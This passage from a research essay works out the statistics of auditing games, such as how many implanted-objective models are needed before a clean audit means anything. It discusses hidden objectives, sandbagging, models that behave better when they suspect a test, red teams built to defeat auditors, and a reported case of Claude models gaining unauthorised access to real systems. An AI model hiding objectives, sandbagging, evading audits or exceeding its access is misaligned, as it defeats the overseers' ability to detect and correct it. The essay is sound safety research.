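A perfect score is also weak evidence if auditors tested only a few models. If they miss a share m of surviving objectives, the chance that they miss none in n models is (1 − m)ⁿ. To bound the miss rate below 10% at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when m is 10%, which takes 29 models. Bounding the miss rate below 5% takes 59 models, and below 1% takes 299. If auditors miss one objective, the 10% and 5% bounds take 46 and 93 models instead.

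The proposed design includes 12 models trained on an objective with a pirate or random vector. Even if the auditors found the objective in all 12, they might still be missing up to 22% of such objectives. The organisers also have to fix the number of models in advance, because these calculations would not hold if they kept adding models until the results looked good.

### Why 16 runs are not 16 models

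An automated auditor can easily produce many results from few models. Each success rate that Sheshadri and colleagues report for AuditBench summarises 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 models. But runs on the same model tend to give similar results. Sixteen runs on the model that was sceptical of AI regulation were enough to show that some tools beat chat alone on that model, but they provide very little evidence of how those tools would do on another.

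Suppose an agent always finds flattery and never finds a secret loyalty. If it is tested 16 times on each of four models, two with each flaw, it will succeed in 32 of 64 runs. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%. But with four other models, the agent might have succeeded in all 64 runs or in none. Because repeated runs on the same model give the same result, the 64 runs provide only four observations of how often the agent can find a new flaw.

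Statisticians correct for this with the correlation ρ between two runs on the same model. For m runs on each model, the number of independent results that each model contributes is

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 16 runs per model and a correlation of 0.5 between those runs, each model counts as 1.9 independent results, and more runs cannot raise this above 2.

Results are also similar across models that share a behaviour. Using chat alone, the AuditBench agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and deference to users in 17 of 64. Its overall success rate was 35.5%, with a margin of error somewhere between about 3 and 25 points. The margin would be about 3 points if all 896 runs were independent, and about 25 points if every run on the same behaviour had the same result, because there would then be only 14 independent results.

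The organisers should therefore add objectives before they add training seeds. With only two objectives, even a thousand models would not show how well auditors find a third. AuditBench would be a convenient source because the training data for all 14 of its behaviours has been released. Versions of its models built on Qwen 3 14B have also been released, and that model takes much less compute to train than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

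Repeated runs are still useful if an auditor would also repeat them in practice. The organisers should then score all the runs on a model as one audit. They should do the same for decoys, because false alarms accumulate. If each run has an independent 5% chance of flagging a clean model, there is a 56% chance that at least one of 16 runs will flag it.

### Comparing steered and unsteered models

Comparing two detection rates takes more models than estimating one. Suppose auditors find 75% of objectives in unsteered models and 50% in steered ones. The organisers would need about 55 independent audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

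The proposed set has only six unsteered models with an objective. Even if the auditors caught all six and only half of the 12 with control vectors, that 50-point gap would narrowly miss significance, with a p-value of 0.054 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples.

With so few models, the most likely result is no significant difference, which a developer could misread as proof that steering doesn't harm audits. To support that conclusion, the organisers have to choose the largest fall in the detection rate they would tolerate and rule out anything worse. If both true rates are 75%, ruling out a fall of more than 15 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 104 models per group, again with an 80% chance of success. Ruling out a fall of more than 10 points takes about 232 per group.

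The red team could reduce these numbers by pairing each steered model with an unsteered one trained on the same objective. In many pairs, the auditors would then succeed on both models or fail on both, because some objectives are easy to find and others hard. If the outcomes differed in only 20% of pairs, about 55 pairs would be enough to rule out a 15-point fall in the success rate.

Both models in a pair must also show the objective equally often, which the red team can arrange by stopping the unsteered model's training early. The organisers should compare false alarms too, because auditors will detect more objectives in steered models if they simply accuse more of them.

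### Which models count, and what counts as a find

A model counts towards the detection rate only if the survival check shows that it still has the objective. Correct clearances of the other models belong in the denominator of the false-alarm rate. Counting these models as misses would be unfair to the auditors. If correct clearances counted as successful detections and steering had removed the objective from eight of 12 models, an auditor who called every model clean would score 67% without looking at any of them.

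The number of guesses matters as much as the choice of models. AuditBench allowed ten. If each guess had an independent 10% chance of being right, at least one would be right 65% of the time. An auditor who had seen the published list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and include the right one 71% of the time, which is better than the agent did with any tool. Even an auditor whose ten guesses were all wrong would have an 18% chance of passing if the judge wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect answers.

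Sheshadri and colleagues designed this format to compare tools, and it suits that purpose because every tool gets the same advantage. But it can't produce a false-alarm rate, because the agent has no way to answer that the model is clean. In a game meant to support clean audit results, auditors should give one verdict and one main hypothesis. They could list other hypotheses for the organisers to analyse separately.

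Partial answers are harder to score. If the objective is deference, "it agrees with users who are wrong" is clearly right and "it flatters people" is wrong, but "it is too agreeable" could be marked either right or wrong. Giving half marks would help little, because two half-right answers protect people less than one fully right answer.

An auditor's answer should count as a detection if it would lead a developer to the problem. To test this, the referee could give the answer to a fresh agent that hasn't seen the key and have it write 100 test questions. The answer passes if the suspect model shows the objective on these questions at least 10 percentage points more often than its clean twin. "Too agreeable" would probably pass, since an agent testing for it would naturally include some mistaken users. For a broad aim such as pleasing reward models, the questions should also have to reveal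 habits the auditor didn't list, because otherwise an auditor who noticed only that the model adds chocolate to recipes would get full credit.

Auditors will sometimes report something true that is not in the answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so their agent could find a real problem and still fail. If the clean twin has the same problem, the referee should give neither credit nor a penalty.

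Finally, auditors should state the probability that the model has a hidden objective. The Brier score is the squared difference between this probability and the truth, which is 1 if the model has a hidden objective and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The score rewards honesty because an auditor who believes the chance is 70% gets the best expected score by answering 70%. In the UK AI Security Institute's game, the blue team's average Brier score would have been 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second. Answering 50% for every model would have scored 0.25. This comparison is a little unfair to the team because the game's rules encouraged extreme probabilities.

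### What a clean audit is worth

A detection rate doesn't tell a developer how likely a model with a clean audit is to have a hidden objective. To work that out, the developer needs Bayes' rule. Let p be the chance of a hidden objective before the audit, d the detection rate and c the share of decoys that the auditors clear. After a clean audit, the chance is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c]

Imagine 1,000 steered models, of which 100 have a hidden objective. Auditors who detect 75% of the hidden objectives will miss 25. If they correctly clear 80% of the other 900 models, they will clear 720. That makes 745 clean audits, 25 of them wrong, so a model with a clean audit has a 3.4% chance of having a hidden objective.

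| Detection rate | Chance left if it was 10% before | Chance left if it was 30% before |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 9.8% | 29.5% |
| 75% | 3.4% | 11.8% |
| 95% | 0.7% | 2.6% |

The lowest rate in the table is about what the AuditBench agent achieved on the hardest group of models. At that rate, a clean audit provides almost no evidence that a model lacks an objective, because auditors clear 78% of models with an objective and 80% of those without one.

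The share of decoys cleared has much less effect on these figures. With a detection rate of 95%, lowering that share from 80% to 60% raises the remaining chance only from 0.7% to 0.9%. False alarms matter mainly after a model fails. In the example with 1,000 models, the auditors flag 75 that have an objective and 180 that don't, so seven in ten flags are wrong. A flag should start an investigation, and a developer who gets too many false alarms may stop investigating.

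An uncertain detection rate makes the conclusion from a clean audit uncertain too. With three successes in four attempts, the true rate could be from 19% to 99%, so the chance that a model has a problem despite a clean audit could be from 0.1% to 10.1%. The organisers couldn't tell whether the audit had settled the matter or accomplished nothing. It is safer to use the lower end of the interval for the detection rate. If auditors catch the problem in all 29 models, the lower end is 90%, which leaves a chance of about 1.4%.

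Nobody knows the right prior probability that a real model has a hidden objective, but the game can provide an estimate for a specific case. If two of six models keep the objective after training with a matching vector, a developer who steers the same way on similar data might start with a prior of about one third. That figure applies only to data that teach an objective. The prior for ordinary data is presumably much lower, so a developer should calculate the result for several priors.

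A second clean audit lowers the chance further if the two audits tend to miss different models. Two independent audits that each detect 75% would reduce a 10% chance to 1.1%. If the second auditor misses exactly the models the first one missed and clears the same decoys, the chance stays at 3.4%. AuditBench gives some reason to vary the tools. Summaries of automated test conversations helped the agent find deference but lowered its success on animal welfare from 60 to 37 of 64 runs. Using each method once would probably work better than using either method twice.

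### From models built for a game to models built for use

All of this assumes that the detection rate from the game also applies to the new model. Sheshadri and colleagues doubt that it fully does, because their models each learned one behaviour from a narrow set of examples, which may make them easier to audit than a model whose bad behaviour came from many parts of its training.

One of the successes depended on the data used to train the behaviour into the model. The agent rarely discovered through chat that a model was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and none of the white-box tools helped. With a tool that makes the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one such model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users said they worked at Anthropic because the training data was full of users who did. A model that came to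 favour its maker during ordinary training would have no such concentrated set of examples for the tool to reveal.

Implanted flaws can also be unrealistically hard to find. Taylor and Bloom point out that training can teach a model directly when to underperform, so it never has to reason about the decision. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons would probably have to reason about when and how to do it, and an auditor might see that in its reasoning. But such a model might also actively resist attempts to bring out its hidden abilities, which theirs did not.

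They also doubt that their models saw themselves as sandbagging, which may be why getting them to write the user's turn revealed nothing. Steering could similarly remove a model's understanding of its objective but leave some of the habits. Tools that depend on confessions would then fail, even though bad behaviour remained. The red team's separate measurements of confessions and behaviour would show which models these are, and the organisers could report a detection rate for them alone.

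Current models often recognise tests, a difficulty that a fine-tuned Llama may not pose. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tools linked this recognition to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much, or in which direction, the recognition changes the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, auditors will detect fewer of its flaws than they did in the game.

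The auditors will behave differently too. In a game, they know that someone has probably planted a flaw, so they keep looking. Auditors who have cleared the last 20 real models may stop sooner. Their detection and false-alarm rates would then both be lower than in the game. An organisation could test this by adding a few game models to its routine audits without telling the auditors.

The red team may also have overlooked the hardest case. If it follows published recipes, the detection rate applies only to those recipes. In AuditBench, changing only the training recipe moved average success between 22% and 51%, and nobody knows which end is closer to the rate for a real model. A second red team that knows the auditors' methods and earlier results should therefore choose the data, vector, dose and concealment training that it expects to defeat the auditors. The organisers should report the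 results for its models separately, because averaging them with results for easier models would hide the weakness.

### An evaluator's doubts about a real case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) draws this kind of inference about models in use. Anthropic argues that its most capable models are very unlikely to have unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive. It bases this partly on experience with training processes deliberately designed to cause misalignment and partly on its alignment assessment of the models themselves, which is roughly how a developer would argue from an auditing game followed by a clean audit. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

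Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

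The reviewers did not trust the detection rate, so by Bayes' rule the lack of alarming findings could not reassure them much. They were also reassured by the model's limited capabilities, which reduced the harm an undetected objective could do. That reassurance will weaken as models improve, whereas a measured detection rate would directly address their doubt about detection. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

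In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because weeks of public use had brought no major incident. But incidents can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One case, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did not identify it until August.

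Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present", even though nobody had built the models to deceive the auditors. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that no permitted action can solve.

The search for these incidents shows how hard it is to know what a search has missed. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. A fourth turned up in a set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had left out. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but if we treat them as independent tests of the scan, its true miss rate could still be as high as 53%. Planting realistic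 fake incidents among the transcripts would have given a much better estimate.

### Thresholds for each conclusion

The minimum standards below are proposals. They are strictest for clean audits, because a developer who wrongly trusts one may release a dangerous model.

| Conclusion | Proposed minimum |
|---|---|
| The tools work on steered models | Auditors find at least 21 of 30 surviving objectives and flag at most 6 of 30 steered decoys |
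| Steering does not make auditing harder | The organisers rule out a fall in detection of more than 15 points, with 95% confidence |
| A clean audit of a new steered model is reassuring | Auditors find all of 59 surviving objectives, or 92 of 93, and clear at least 80% of steered decoys |

**The tools work.** If auditors detect an objective in 21 of the 30 models that have one, the interval for the detection rate starts at 51%. If they raise false alarms on six of 30 clean models, the interval for the false-alarm rate ends at 39%. Even at these unfavourable ends, the auditors flag models with an objective more often than clean ones. That would justify using the tools, but not relying on them. Ideally, the 30 models with objectives would each have a different one. If the red team can't devise that many, it could use ten objectives with three models each, but the intervals would then be somewhat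 too narrow.

**Steering should lower the detection rate by no more than 15 percentage points.** This limit is a compromise between the size of drop that would matter and the size the organisers have the resources to measure. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective before the audit. A clean audit would reduce that chance to 3.4% if the detection rate were 75%, or to 5.3% if it were 60%. A second audit with different tools could plausibly make up for the difference. The false-alarm rate for steered decoys should also be no more than a similar margin above the rate for unsteered ones.

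If auditors find all of 59 hidden objectives, we can be 95% confident that their detection rate is above 95%. At that rate, a clean audit lowers a 10% prior chance of a hidden objective to below 1%, and a 30% chance to below 3%. These figures use the low end of the confidence interval, so the auditors' true detection rate is probably higher.

The 59 models should also cover many objectives, including kinds that the auditors did not see while developing their tools. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 models with six of the 14 behaviours, including deference, so the tools may do better on those behaviours than on unfamiliar ones. At least 29 of the models should come from the red team trying to defeat the auditors, so that catching all 29 would be enough to bound the miss rate below 10%. The steering method, range of doses and type of base model should match the developer's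 own.

No auditor in the games and benchmarks described above has come close to this standard. But AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and expects better use of the same tools to raise the scores. Testing to this standard is practical on small models. If the objective survives steering in a third of them, the red team has to train about 177 models to get 59 that still have it. At 15 minutes each, training would take one processor about two days, plus the time for the survival checks and the audits. The same number of runs on models close to commercial size would take far more computation, and a developer might have to settle for fewer.

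A smaller game can still be useful if the organisers publish a confidence interval with the score. For example, 12 finds in 12 models would put the detection rate above 78%, and a clean audit would then reduce a 10% chance of a hidden problem to about 3%. Whether 3% is acceptable depends on what the model will be able to do.
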